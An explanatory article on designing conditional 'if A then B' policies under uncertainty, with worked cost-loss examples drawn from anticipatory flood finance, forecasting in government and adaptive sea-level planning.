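# Conditional policies under uncertainty: designing, forecasting and testing "if A then B" rules

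## What a conditional policy is and what it replaces

A conditional policy is a decision that an organisation takes in advance, in the form "if A happens, or becomes likely enough, we do X". The event or state of the world after "if" is the condition. Relief agencies use such rules to release money when a flood forecast passes an agreed level. Central banks have used them to tell markets when interest rates might change, and flood-defence planners have used them to decide when a barrier needs raising. Some AI companies have used them to promise extra safeguards if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities.

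The usual alternative is a plan for whatever outcome the planners think most likely. Picture a river town where the chance of a flood this season is 30%. A dry season is the better bet, so the council writes: "We expect no flood this year and will spend the maintenance budget on roads." The forecast is reasonable, but the plan contains no instruction for the other 30%. If the river rises in August, the council has to meet, agree on how bad things are and find the money while the water comes up. It could have written this:

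> If the regional river service issues a flood alert for the town's gauge between 1 May and 31 October, the town engineer puts up the barriers and clears the riverside warehouses within four days, using the 6 million in the flood reserve. If the gauge is out of order, the engineer calls the council instead. The rule lapses on 31 October.

The council now has to decide what to monitor and which actions are worth taking after an alert, rather than correctly guess how the season will turn out.

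Planning around a best guess is common even where far more is at stake. According to *Value of Precision*, a study of how people state probabilities in foreign policy, planners following US military doctrine are supposed to look for the courses of action most likely to succeed, but they do not necessarily have to state the probability of success. Without that figure, it is hard to tell later what news should have changed the plan.

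Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, allows an unusually clean comparison between emergency funding with and without a rule agreed in advance. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF, 2025) had such a rule for Cuba. The forecast reached the agreed values on 24 October, the rule took effect within four minutes, and 4 million dollars became available five days before the storm hit the island. Jamaica had no such rule. UN analysts had flagged the storm as a historic danger to Jamaica on 23 October, but the fund allocated its 4 million dollars only after landfall on 28 October. Even this was several days sooner than it might have been, because the analysts were already watching the storm for Cuba and Haiti. The comparison covers only speed, not how much more good the early money did.

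### The parts of a usable rule

The town's rule has an indicator, meaning the measurement or forecast that shows whether the condition holds or is coming, and a source for it, the river service. The trigger is the value at which the action starts automatically, here a full alert rather than a lower grade of warning. Some organisations prefer a review point, where decision-makers must reconsider but need not act. The four days are the lead time, from the start of the action until it takes effect, so the alert has to come at least that far ahead of the water. The rule also specifies the action, the person who must carry it out and the money that pays for it. The expiry date keeps the rule from staying in force after the barriers and budget it depends on are gone. The line about the broken gauge is an exception, or escape clause, written in advance because organisations otherwise tend to discover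 their exceptions only when they need to act.

CERF lists only a trigger, an action plan, financing, and a learning component that gathers evidence on how the rule worked. The other parts still appear in practice. CERF usually commits money for an initial two years to limit how much it has promised at any one time. In November 2025 that total was 124.7 million dollars across 25 rules. On responsibility, PreventionWeb's *Nepal* (2026) describes a national framework that gives one government body, the disaster risk reduction authority, the lead role in coordinating early action.

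The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society has had a flood rule with nearly all of these parts since July 2021. *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), gives a candid account of what happened when the rule was triggered. Both stages of the rule depend on forecasts for the river at Bahadurabad station. In stage one, staff check 51 runs of a global river model that forecasts 15 days ahead. If at least half of the runs show the flow passing a level that the river reaches about once in five years, and staying there for three days, volunteers start listing households. In stage two, cash goes out only if the national flood forecasting centre, which looks five days ahead, expects the water to rise 0.85 metres above the danger level and stay there for three days. The designers matched that height to an expected impact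 of households losing more than a quarter of their assets, or more than 40% of people in the exposed localities being affected.

Stage one was triggered on 9 July 2024. On 12 and 13 July volunteers collected details of about 5,800 households. On 14 July the forecast showed the river falling, and the committee in charge, after talking to IFRC and partner societies, decided against stage two. The 4,200 households due to receive cash therefore got none, but volunteers passed flood warnings to about 28,000 people and helped 35 households evacuate. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update#1* (2026), 248,188 of the 259,432 Swiss francs remained unspent, so the activation cost about 11,000 francs. Under the update, the leftover money funds an extension of the same rule to 31 October 2026, while the Society works on a version that also covers the Padma river.

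The rule worked on its own terms, but 2024 was not a mild year. In September, IFRC launched an appeal for 7.5 million francs to help 400,000 people affected by the monsoon floods, and CERF paid out 6.2 million dollars that year under a separate rule for floods in Bangladesh. A country can have a bad flood season while the water at one gauge stays below the threshold, so the choice of indicator affects who gets help at least as much as the choice of action does.

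### Three statements that share the word "if"

Three sentences about the river town look much alike:

- If the alert sounds, a flood is 77% likely.
- If we put up the barriers, a flood will do less damage.
- If the alert sounds, we put up the barriers.

The sentence about the 77% is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one thing given that another holds. This is usually written P(B|A), read as "the probability of B given A", so here P(flood|alert) = 0.77. Anyone can check the forecast by counting how often floods follow alerts, which should be about 77% of the time over many alerts. The sentence about the barriers and the damage is a causal claim. It compares what happens with the barriers up to what would have happened without them, so counting floods is not enough to test it. The sentence in which the council commits itself to act is a rule, which the council can keep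 or break but which is neither true nor false. It is a good rule only if the forecast and the causal claim behind it are both sound.

Nobody tries to prevent floods by disconnecting the siren, but in other fields it is easy to mistake a sign of an outcome for its cause. The public forecasting website Metaculus runs questions in pairs, and *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs* gives the example of whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, will fall below 1 trillion dollars in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing has more than 5% of the market in March 2024, and whether it will if Bing does not. Suppose forecasters give a higher probability in the case where Bing does well. Bing's growth may hurt Alphabet, or Alphabet may have problems of its own that also help Bing, and the two forecasts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The difference hardly matters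 to an investor, but it matters a great deal to a government choosing whether to bring the condition about.

### Three plans for one river town

*Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* describes an earlier flood pilot. To choose a trigger, its designers asked what water level causes harm, how much time the forecast gives, how probable the flood is at that point, and "how often will we act in vain?" The river town can calculate the answer to the last question.

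The town has a 30% chance of a flood this season. An average flood costs it 20 million. Preparing costs 6 million and prevents three quarters of the loss, so an average flood still does 5 million of damage if the town has prepared. The alert sounds before 80% of floods and in 10% of seasons without a flood.

In 100 seasons like this one, we would expect 30 to have a flood. The alert sounds before 24 of these floods and misses the other six. It also sounds in seven of the 70 dry seasons, and these are false alarms (relief agencies call this "acting in vain"). The alert therefore sounds in 31 seasons, and 24 of them have a flood, which gives the 77% above. In the other 69 seasons there is no alert, and six of them have a flood, so the chance of a flood without an alert is about 9%.

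Expected cost is the average cost over all those seasons, calculated by multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results. The costs below are in millions.

| Season | Chance | Assume no flood | Always prepare | Prepare on an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, alert sounds | 24% | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Flood, no alert | 6% | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| No flood, alert sounds | 7% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
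| No flood, no alert | 63% | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.26 |

Preparing every season has the highest expected cost. The town spends 6 million each season to avert a 15 million loss in three seasons out of ten, which saves only 4.5 million a season on average. Preparing is worthwhile once the chance of a flood exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it averts, which is 6/15, or 40%. This is called the action threshold. Without the alert service, the chance is 30%, below the threshold. An alert raises the chance to 77% and the absence of one lowers it to 9%, so the rule spends the money mostly in the seasons that need it. The rule saves an average of 1.74 million a season compared with doing nothing, so the town should pay at most that much each season for the alert service. A perfect alert would reduce the expected cost to 3.3 million a season.

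The rule also tolerates a fair amount of error in the 30%, which is only an estimate. If the alert's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, preparing on an alert is the cheapest of the three plans for any flood probability between about 8% and 75%. A council with a decent alert can therefore be badly wrong about the probability and still choose well, whereas planning for one outcome requires a roughly correct estimate. This is the strongest practical argument for conditional rules in many fields where nobody trusts the underlying odds.

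An unreliable alert removes this advantage. Suppose the siren sounds before only half of the floods and in 40% of dry seasons. The chance of a flood after an alert is then 35%, still under the threshold, and a town that acts on the siren pays 6.33 million on average, more than if it ignored the siren.

Slow action is similarly harmful. If the barriers take four days and the water arrives in two, the town may spend the full 6 million and avert only a quarter of the loss, which raises the rule's expected cost to 6.66 million. The rule breaks even when the barriers avert about 39% of the loss. Bangladesh Red Crescent volunteers also struggled to collect household data in the short time before the expected flood. IFRC recommended registering vulnerable families before the season starts, to leave less work between the alert and the flood.

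Sometimes an action is cheap enough to take every time, so no rule is needed. If preparing cost 1 million, total costs would average 2.5 million with preparation every season and 2.71 million with preparation only after an alert, because the occasional loss from a missed event would outweigh the savings from preparing less often.

Expected cost also doesn't show how bad the worst season can be. Under the rule, the town is unprepared and takes the full 20 million loss in about six seasons out of a hundred. If it always prepares, its worst season costs 11 million. A town that a 20 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay the extra 3.24 million a season, on average, to avoid that risk.

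### Bringing conditional forecasts into government

Most government decisions have no warning signal to act on and no long record of similar cases from which to estimate probabilities. Several people have proposed using forecasters to supply them. The fullest outline, Spokojny's *Forecasting in Policymaking* (2022), describes four ways to use forecasting in US foreign policy. Officials could have forecasts available, or forecasters could run early-warning systems for particular dangers such as mass killings. Forecasters could also estimate each option's chance of success, along with a baseline for doing nothing. Most ambitiously, officials could turn every empirical claim in a policy proposal into a forecasting question, which Spokojny considers unworkable for the foreseeable future.

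Conditional forecasts belong to the model in which forecasters compare options. Spokojny describes them as statements that if the United States takes some action, the world will depart from the status quo in a predicted way. By the distinction drawn above, such a statement is a causal claim phrased as a forecast, and causal claims are the harder of the two to get right. Spokojny expects conditional forecasts to make debate rely more on evidence and to let officials learn from which of their interventions worked. Officials would first have to name a goal specific enough that they could tell if they had missed it. For US weapons deliveries to Ukraine, "a complete withdrawal of Russian troops" meets that standard, but "push back against the invasion" is too vague. Forecasters can then also ask questions with definite answers about steps toward the goal, such as how many units finish training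 on the new weapons.

This demand for a checkable goal would be useful even if the forecasts were mediocre. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90% depending on context, so an adviser who uses the phrase can hardly be wrong. If advocates of rival policies put numbers on their predictions, the side with the less accurate numbers has to admit its mistakes or try to play them down. The hope is that this makes policy arguments more honest.

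Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasting contests track trends, such as how many people will die of COVID-19, but seldom ask how a policy that a government is debating would change them. During the pandemic, they had forecasters with outstanding track records estimate the effect of 13 US government policies on COVID-19 deaths, and ranked the policies by these estimates.

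Others want to combine forecasts with scenario planning, in which officials imagine several different futures without saying how likely each is. Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021) proposed attaching probabilities to the scenarios. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn this into a procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of the RAND research institute and Metaculus. Planners break each scenario into observable signals and write a forecasting question for each. When a question resolves in a way that contradicts a key assumption, they review the plan.

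Some of the reasons for doubt come from the people making the proposals. Spokojny reports that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from two large government-linked tournaments, and expects officials to resent forecasters working in their area. Spokojny also relies on the well-known finding that trained amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) reexamined the underlying study and found that a fair comparison cut the advantage to about 10%, which was not statistically significant. The same article cites the forecaster Michael Story, who said that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's adviser, found explanations of how the virus spreads and what the government could do about it much more useful than the percentages. Likewise, in the river town, 77% is useful only because somebody already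 knows that barriers work and how long they take to put up. Spokojny says nobody has rigorously studied whether conditional forecasts would improve foreign policy decisions.

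## Setting the probability at which to act

The river town's siren is useful because 77% is well above the town's action threshold. That threshold depends on how much preparing costs and how much it saves, so the town can calculate it long before the river rises.

### Costs, savings and false alarms

Let p be the probability of a flood, C the cost of preparing, L the damage from a flood if the town has not prepared, and A the part of that damage that preparing would prevent. For the town, C is 6 million, L is 20 million and A is 15 million.

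If the town does nothing, its expected cost is pL. If it prepares, it pays C for certain and still suffers the remaining damage, L − A, whenever a flood comes. Preparing is therefore cheaper when

C + p(L − A) < pL

The pL terms cancel and leave C < pA, so the town should prepare when p is greater than C/A, which is 6/15, or 40%. This threshold doesn't depend on the total damage L, so a town with 200 million at stake should also act at 40% if its barriers cost 6 million and save 15 million. Forecasters usually assume that the action prevents the whole loss, so that A equals L, and they call C/L the cost-loss ratio.

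So far, preparing costs the same whether or not the flood comes. In practice a false alarm often costs extra, because shops close for nothing and people grumble about the council. If D is this extra cost, the town pays it with probability 1 − p, and the condition becomes

C + p(L − A) + (1 − p)D < pL

which rearranges to p > (C + D)/(A + D). With D at 3 million, the threshold rises from 40% to 9/18, or 50%. The town's siren still clears that bar easily, since 77% of its alerts prove right. A false alarm would have to cost an extra 25 million or so before the town did better to ignore the siren. D can also be negative. If the town can return 2 million worth of unused supplies after a false alarm, the threshold falls to 4/13, about 31%.

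*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) describes two large false alarms. In 1995, about 200,000 people in the Netherlands left their homes, but the dykes held. In southern Africa, farmers planted less land because forecasters expected the 1998 El Niño to bring drought, and there was a public backlash when the drought did not come. The lost harvest is a good example of D, because planting less is sensible in a drought but expensive without one.

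### Choosing a trigger from past forecasts

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Red Cross/Red Crescent Climate Centre, wanted to help relief agencies make the case to donors for acting early. Their method takes a candidate trigger, such as a forecast probability of 50%, and sorts past occasions into four boxes:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at or above the trigger | Hit (a) | False alarm (b) |
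| Forecast below the trigger | Miss (c) | Correct rejection (d) |

The share of alarms that prove right is a/(a + b), which they call the correct alarm ratio. With n for the total number of occasions, they count an action as worthwhile if

L(a + c)/n > C(a + b)/n + Db/n + Lc/n

The left side is the average cost of never acting. The right side is the sum of the cost of acting on every alarm, the extra cost of false alarms and the losses from misses. Like the forecasters, they assume that acting prevents the whole loss, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If it prevents only part, A replaces L, the misses cancel and the inequality reduces to a/(a + b) > (C + D)/(A + D).

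The right side of the inequality is again the action threshold, but it is compared with an average over all alarms, so a rule can pass this test while many of its alarms lose money. Suppose the river town has no siren and relies on a weaker seasonal outlook that gives a probability of flooding. Over 100 seasons, the outlook gives 75% in 16, 50% in 20, 25% in 24 and 5% in 40. It is calibrated, so floods follow in 12, 10, 6 and 2 of those seasons, respectively. Costs are in millions per season.

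| Prepare when the outlook is at least | Seasons prepared | Floods among them | Share right | Expected cost | Expected cost if D is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 12 | 75% | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| 50% | 36 | 22 | 61% | 4.86 | 5.28 |
| 25% | 60 | 28 | 47% | 5.40 | 6.36 |
| 5% (always) | 100 | 30 | 30% | 7.50 | 9.60 |
| Never prepare | 0 | 0 | – | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The 25% trigger satisfies the inequality, because 47% of its alarms are correct and the threshold is 40%. But preparing in the 24 seasons with a forecast of exactly 25% costs 144 million and saves only 90 million. A council that checked only the inequality could choose this trigger and pay 0.54 million a season more than it needs to. If false alarms cost an extra 3 million, the same trigger becomes worse than doing nothing, and the 50% and 75% triggers tie because the threshold is then exactly 50%.

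The better method is to try every trigger and keep the one that costs least. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting extreme rain six hours ahead, does this for each possible cost-loss ratio. This slightly overstates the forecast's value, because it uses the results to choose the trigger. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) therefore describes its figures as the most a forecast could be worth, not what a road crew would gain from a trigger fixed beforehand. A planner with enough data should choose the trigger using some years and check it on others.

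Coughlan de Perez and colleagues illustrate their method with a pilot alert service for surface-water flooding in England and Wales. An advisory, the lowest grade of alert, meant a 10% chance of rain above a set intensity. Flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories in the case-study areas, so anyone who acted on all of them would have acted in vain 75% of the time. With so few cases, the long-run share of correct advisories could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 41%.

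A 25% probability justifies an action that averts losses of more than four times its cost, if false alarms cost nothing extra. Emergency responders, however, said that below about 70%, raising awareness was the only feasible action. For the river town, 70% would be the right threshold only if each false alarm cost an extra 15 million, which is 2.5 times the cost of preparing.

One explanation is that residents benefit from a timely evacuation, while the official who ordered it takes the blame if no flood comes. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that this makes many employees hesitate to act without complete certainty. A rule agreed in advance should help, since the official can point to it. The pilot did not yet have such rules. Although 86% of the responders found the alerts useful, only 59% said they had acted on the advisories, and many were still working out internal plans.

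### What a forecast is worth to its user

Forecasters measure a forecast's usefulness for such decisions by its relative economic value. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) defines this scale so that a forecast no more useful than the event's long-run frequency scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The river town pays 6 million a season if it knows only the 30% long-run frequency, and 3.3 million with a perfect alert. The siren lowers the cost to 4.26 million, which is 64% of the saving from a perfect alert, so it scores 0.64. The outlook scores 0.42 with the best trigger and 0.22 with the 25% trigger.

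The same forecast can be valuable to one user and useless to another. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single yes/no forecast with an ensemble, which is many runs of a model whose agreement gives a probability. One day ahead, the yes/no forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56. The ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89, because each user can pick a trigger to suit their own costs. For strong winds, though, the ensemble's range one day ahead was only 0.04 to 0.25, so a user with the river town's ratio of 0.40 would gain nothing from it. From day seven, the ensemble's wind forecast had no value for any user.

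All of this assumes that the outlook's probabilities match how often floods occur. Suppose floods follow only 7 of the 20 seasons in which the outlook gives a 50% chance. The real chance is then 35%, and a town that trusts the outlook spends 120 million over those seasons to save 105 million. Acting is still worthwhile only when the real chance is above 40%, so with this outlook the town should wait for a stated 75%. An outlook can also understate the chance. If floods follow 10 of the 24 seasons marked 25%, the real chance is 42%, and a town waiting for a higher figure misses seasons worth preparing for. Counting hits and false alarms at each trigger corrects for both errors, if the record is long enough.

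A forecast can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong around the probabilities that matter to a particular user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared the European weather centre's ensemble with a machine-learning model on European weather in 2021. The two were about equally good at forecasting temperature 15 days ahead on standard measures. The paper then simulated growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Using the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops that die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for crops that mild cold damages. These percentages are illustrative, because Raeth and Ludwig found no published figures for the growers' costs and had to invent them, but they show that users should test a forecast on their own decision before choosing a supplier.

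Even a well-chosen trigger can take years to pay off. In *Playing the long game*, MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021) simulated a hazard that strikes one year in five and an action that costs 200 dollars and averts a loss of 1,000. Their example is a yearly forecast that catches 80% of events, with 40% of its alarms false. Acting on it costs about 93 dollars a year on average, including losses, compared with 200 for always acting or never acting. Yet an agency would need about 20 years to be 95% confident of having saved money compared with never acting. With a forecast that catches 40% of events and has 60% false alarms, it would need at least 50 years. MacLeod and colleagues warn that a run of early failures could end a programme long before then.

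### Cheap steps first, within a budget

Using a single trigger for every step wastes money when some steps are much cheaper than others. Suppose the town spends 1 million of its 6 million on clearing the warehouses, which saves 6 million in a flood, and the other 5 million on the barriers, which save 9 million. The thresholds are then 17% for the warehouses and 56% for the barriers. The town should therefore clear the warehouses when the outlook gives a 25% chance of a flood, but put up the barriers only when it gives 75%. This lowers the town's expected cost from 4.86 to 4.64 million a season with the same forecast.

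Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recommend that planners first discard any action they cannot finish in time, then match the remaining actions to the probability of the forecast. Many of the British responders said they needed more than two hours for most actions. A short-range forecast does not leave enough time to dig a drainage canal, but a team can clear an existing one after a seasonal forecast. A flood drill makes sense at a low probability because little is lost if the flood does not come, whereas an evacuation needs a high probability. The British service had three grades, at 10%, 20% and 40%, so it could have had a different list of actions for each.

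In *Probabilistic Decision Support for Anticipatory Flood Actions in Alexandria City, Egypt*, Young, Bhattacharya and colleagues choose the action with the lowest expected loss instead of using fixed tiers. They recalculate the expected loss of each action between 72 and 12 hours before a possible flood. This uses more of the forecast, but an agency would have to trust the calculation on the day, whereas it can agree on a short list of triggers months ahead.

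Bangladesh's two-stage flood rules are a simple form of tiering, and planners there have tightened the first stage. In the 2020 pilot, preparations began when there was more than a 50% chance of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years (Anticipation Hub, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*). By 2025, the World Food Programme (WFP) rule required the same probability of a flow that the river reaches about once in ten years (Financial Protection Forum, *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh*, 2025). The rule should therefore trigger less often, and for worse floods.

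By the cost-loss formula, 50% looks high for a readiness stage. The Red Crescent's preparations in July 2024 used only about 4% of the budget for its rule. If early registration determines whether households get cash before or after the flood, a much lower probability would justify the expense. WFP has since gone further and registered 500,000 households in advance.

An agency also needs enough money to act every time the rule fires. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues calculate the size of the fund as the average cost of acting:

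T = C(a + b)/n + Db/n

For the town's siren, with D at 3 million, this comes to 1.86 million for the preparations and 0.21 million for the false alarms, or 2.07 million a season. But this is an average, and the number of alarms varies. If we ignore D, ten seasons cost 18.6 million on average, which pays for three alarms. About 38% of ten-season periods have at least four, so a fund equal to the average would often run out. With several grades of forecast, the agency adds up the cost for each grade, without counting any cost twice when one alert follows another for the same flood.

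The budget is often fixed first, as when the German Red Cross gave 100,000 euros to a pilot in Uganda and 50,000 to one in Togo. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest making the payment for each forecast level proportional to the probability of disaster at that level. If a level's share is too small to pay for any useful action, they drop the level and divide the money among the rest. This rule is easy to explain to a donor, but it ignores how much each action saves. They mention allocating by effectiveness as an alternative, which would usually do more good.

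A tight budget also raises the threshold, because money spent now is unavailable for a more certain warning later. Suppose the town can afford to prepare only once in the next three seasons and keeps whatever it does not spend. Preparing gains an average of 1.5 million on a 50% outlook and 5.25 million on a 75% outlook. If the outlook is 50% in the first season, the town should wait, because the expected gain from the two remaining seasons is about 1.9 million. In the second season it should act on a 50% outlook, because the expected gain from the last season is only 1.1 million. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues likewise suggest that an agency could be stricter early in the budget period and spend more freely towards the end.

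### Flood and drought triggers since 2024

MacLeod and colleagues found that relief agencies had rarely used the full method, partly because they lacked reliable figures for losses. The basic option in a British manual, *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM*, is to choose a probability such as 20%, 40% or 60% by judgement and local knowledge, without such figures. Its other options compare costs with benefits, or estimate the average impact of the forecast water levels. Recent research has mostly tried to replace judgement with data or simulation.

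Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Precipitation Forecasts to Anticipate Floods*, looked for the best triggers for acting on forecasts of rain so heavy that it falls less than once in five years. Across large parts of Europe, acting two to three days ahead had high potential value, but acting five days ahead had no value in almost all places. Applied to the rain behind the July 2021 floods in western Europe, their triggers gave accurate warnings at least two to three days in advance. Their data cover only eight years, and an average place sees one or two such events in that time, so the best trigger for any single place remains uncertain.

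Where historical records are short, some researchers start from how many false alarms people will accept. *Small-Area Precipitation Forecasting and Drought–Flood Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Regularized Recurrent Networks* (2026) recommends triggers that produce about one false drought alarm every 500 days and one false flash-flood alarm every 42 days. At that rate, in a place with one flash flood a year, about nine flash-flood alarms in ten would be false even if the system caught every flood. Acting on an alarm would then be worthwhile only if the action saves roughly ten times its cost when a flood comes.

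Others choose the trigger that maximises an accuracy score, and each score implies its own trade-off between misses and false alarms. *Probabilistic early warning of flash floods using Monte Carlo simulation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The index rose from 0.41 with a yes/no method to 0.58 with probabilities and the best trigger. One more alarm improves the index only if its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed the current score. At 0.58, this means a probability above about 37%. That happens to suit the river town but would be far too high for somebody handing out leaflets.

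*Measuring the value of precipitation forecasts in hi-res NWP* (Bouttier and Marchal, 2024) uses a score called F2, which counts a miss about four times as heavily as a false alarm, because the aim was to miss fewer dangerous rainstorms in France. With calibrated forecasts, the trigger that maximises F2 is never above 20%. That may be right for a public warning, but a town that spent 6 million on barriers at a 20% probability would lose 3 million on average each time. Anyone who takes a trigger from a study should first check which score it was chosen to maximise.

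False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. In *Determining the threshold of issuing flash flood warnings*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this effect in Liulin, a Chinese town where 21 people died in a flash flood in August 2021 despite warnings. Their 500 simulated residents trust warnings more after a correct one and less after a false alarm or a miss. Residents who trust warnings too little wait for their neighbours to leave, and those neighbours may be waiting too. When residents gave warnings a weight of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone reached shelter in time.

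Zhang and colleagues looked for the trigger probability that led to the fewest casualties and ignored the cost of evacuating, so lost trust is the only reason in their model not to warn every time. The more accurate the forecasts, the lower the probability at which it was best to warn. The size of this effect depends on assumed changes in trust, which the researchers varied but did not measure in Liulin. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in which a higher share of false warnings was associated with more deaths and injuries, and an experiment in which people made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare.

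### Losses without a price

The formula needs A in the same units as C, but there is no agreed monetary value for a death or a child taken out of school. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues leave such losses to the judgement of the people who carry out the rule. The formula can still narrow the question. Suppose the river town's council wants to prepare whenever the outlook gives a probability of 25%. That is worthwhile only if A is at least 24 million, since 6/24 is 25%. The barriers save 15 million in property, so the council only has to decide whether preventing the deaths and disruption is worth at least another 9 million, which people may well agree on even if they could never agree on the value of a life.

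Planners can also set triggers by the number of people affected instead of the money lost. According to PreventionWeb, planners did this for the August 2025 floods in Pakistan, using the population they expected to be affected in each province and district. This avoids treating a flood in a rich district as worse just because its houses cost more. Planners still have to decide how many affected people justify the expense of acting.

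Money is also a poor measure when one party pays and another suffers. MacLeod and colleagues note that international donors fund the early action but do not bear the worst losses. A few hundred dollars matters little to a donor, but losing an only cow worth that much can put a family in debt for years. Counting the family's losses at more than their market price raises A and lowers the threshold.

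The same reasoning applies to the town itself if it could not easily absorb a 20 million loss. Suppose an unprepared flood would also force the council to borrow on bad terms and close services, doing another 10 million of harm that the barriers would prevent. A is then 25 million and the threshold is 24%, so preparing at 25% is right after all. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) reports that some American road agencies go further, treating the roads at any chance of snow or ice because the consequences are so severe.

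Preparing out of caution at a probability p below the threshold costs C − pA more on average than not preparing. For the town, that is 0.75 million at 35% and 2.25 million at 25%. This extra cost is like an insurance premium. Paying 0.75 million seems fair for avoiding a possible 15 million loss, but a council might reasonably balk at 2.25 million. Near the threshold, acting and not acting cost about the same on average, so slight caution adds little cost and the council need not worry much about getting the threshold exactly right.

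In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), rain and wind forecasts provided little value to users who would act at a probability below 1%. With an ensemble of 50 runs, the lowest probability above zero is one run in 50, or 2%. Someone who wants to act at 0.5% may do better to act every time, whatever the forecast, or to build permanent protection.

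Waiting for certainty can also mean acting too late. In April 2026, heavy rain threatened Moulavibazar in north-eastern Bangladesh, where a draft national rule for flash floods was ready. WFP reports that the working group confirmed the trigger on 28 April, after measurements showed the river already above its danger level, and by then water had reached the crop fields.

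## Linking rules into a plan that adapts over years

The river town can put up its barriers in four days, but a storm-surge barrier across an estuary takes decades to build. A country therefore has to start on a new one long before the sea is about to top the old one. Because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, its planners can agree now on a sequence of measures and start each one at a set sea level rather than on a set date. They can choose those levels so that each measure is ready before the previous one reaches its limit.

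In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, working on Dutch water policy, published a procedure for linking rules into a plan that adapts over years, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. It suits what Marchau, Walker and colleagues call deep uncertainty in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), where experts do not know, or decision makers cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely each future is or which outcomes matter most. They use the Channel Tunnel to warn against relying on a single forecast. Most studies ignored competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than those studies had predicted.

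### Limits first, dates later

Suppose a coastal town wants to keep the yearly chance of a sea flood below 1 in 1,000. The procedure starts with this objective because planners need it to judge when a measure is no longer good enough. They then work out the conditions under which each measure stops meeting the objective, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its tipping point. The town's existing barrier is adequate up to 50 cm of sea-level rise. Engineers can calculate this limit without knowing whether the sea will reach it in 2060 or 2110, so planners who disagree about the climate can still agree on the limit.

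Next, the planners arrange the alternatives into sequences, called pathways. The town could replace the barrier, which takes 20 years and protects up to 150 cm. Or it could first raise the walls behind the old barrier, which takes eight years and makes the system adequate up to 70 cm, and replace the barrier later. The planners then choose an indicator, here the sea level at the town's tide gauge, set a trigger for starting each measure, and keep monitoring.

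The trigger has to allow for the lead time:

trigger = limit − (rate of rise × lead time)

At 1 cm a year, the sea rises 20 cm during the 20 years it takes to build a new barrier, so the town must start when the rise reaches 30 cm. At 2 cm a year, the sea rises 40 cm in that time, so the town must start at 10 cm. Suppose the sea has already risen 15 cm when scientists revise the rate from 1 cm to 2 cm. The town thought it had 15 years before it had to start, but it is already two and a half years late.

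Raising the walls first delays the need for a new barrier. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, the town starts on the walls at 42 cm and on the barrier at 50 cm. At 2 cm a year, it has to start the barrier at 30 cm and the walls at 34 cm, so work on the barrier begins first even though it is the last measure in the sequence. Planners who look only at the order of completion can easily miss this.

Reviews add a further delay. If officials check the gauge every five years, the sea may pass 30 cm just after a check. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, they should therefore start the new barrier at any review that finds a rise of more than 25 cm. Few governments would commit billions automatically because of a tide gauge reading, so long-term plans mostly rely on review points instead of triggers.

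### When the trend accelerates or jumps about

The formula assumes a steady rate. Suppose the sea is rising by 1 cm a year when it reaches 30 cm, and the rate then increases by 0.05 cm a year each year. The town starts building on schedule, but the rise reaches 50 cm after less than 15 years, and the old barrier is inadequate for the last five years of the work. The town should have started at about 25 cm, but the sea was then rising by only 0.73 cm a year, so the formula would have put the trigger at 35 cm.

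Noise in the record causes a different problem, because winds and air pressure move a gauge's yearly average up and down by a few centimetres. If the typical deviation is 3 cm and the true rate is 1 cm a year, the rate estimated from ten years of readings could easily be anything from about 0.35 to 1.65 cm a year, which puts the trigger between 17 and 43 cm. Twenty years of readings narrow the trigger's range to between 25 and 35 cm. But an acceleration takes longer to show up in a longer record, because the slow early years pull down the estimated rate.

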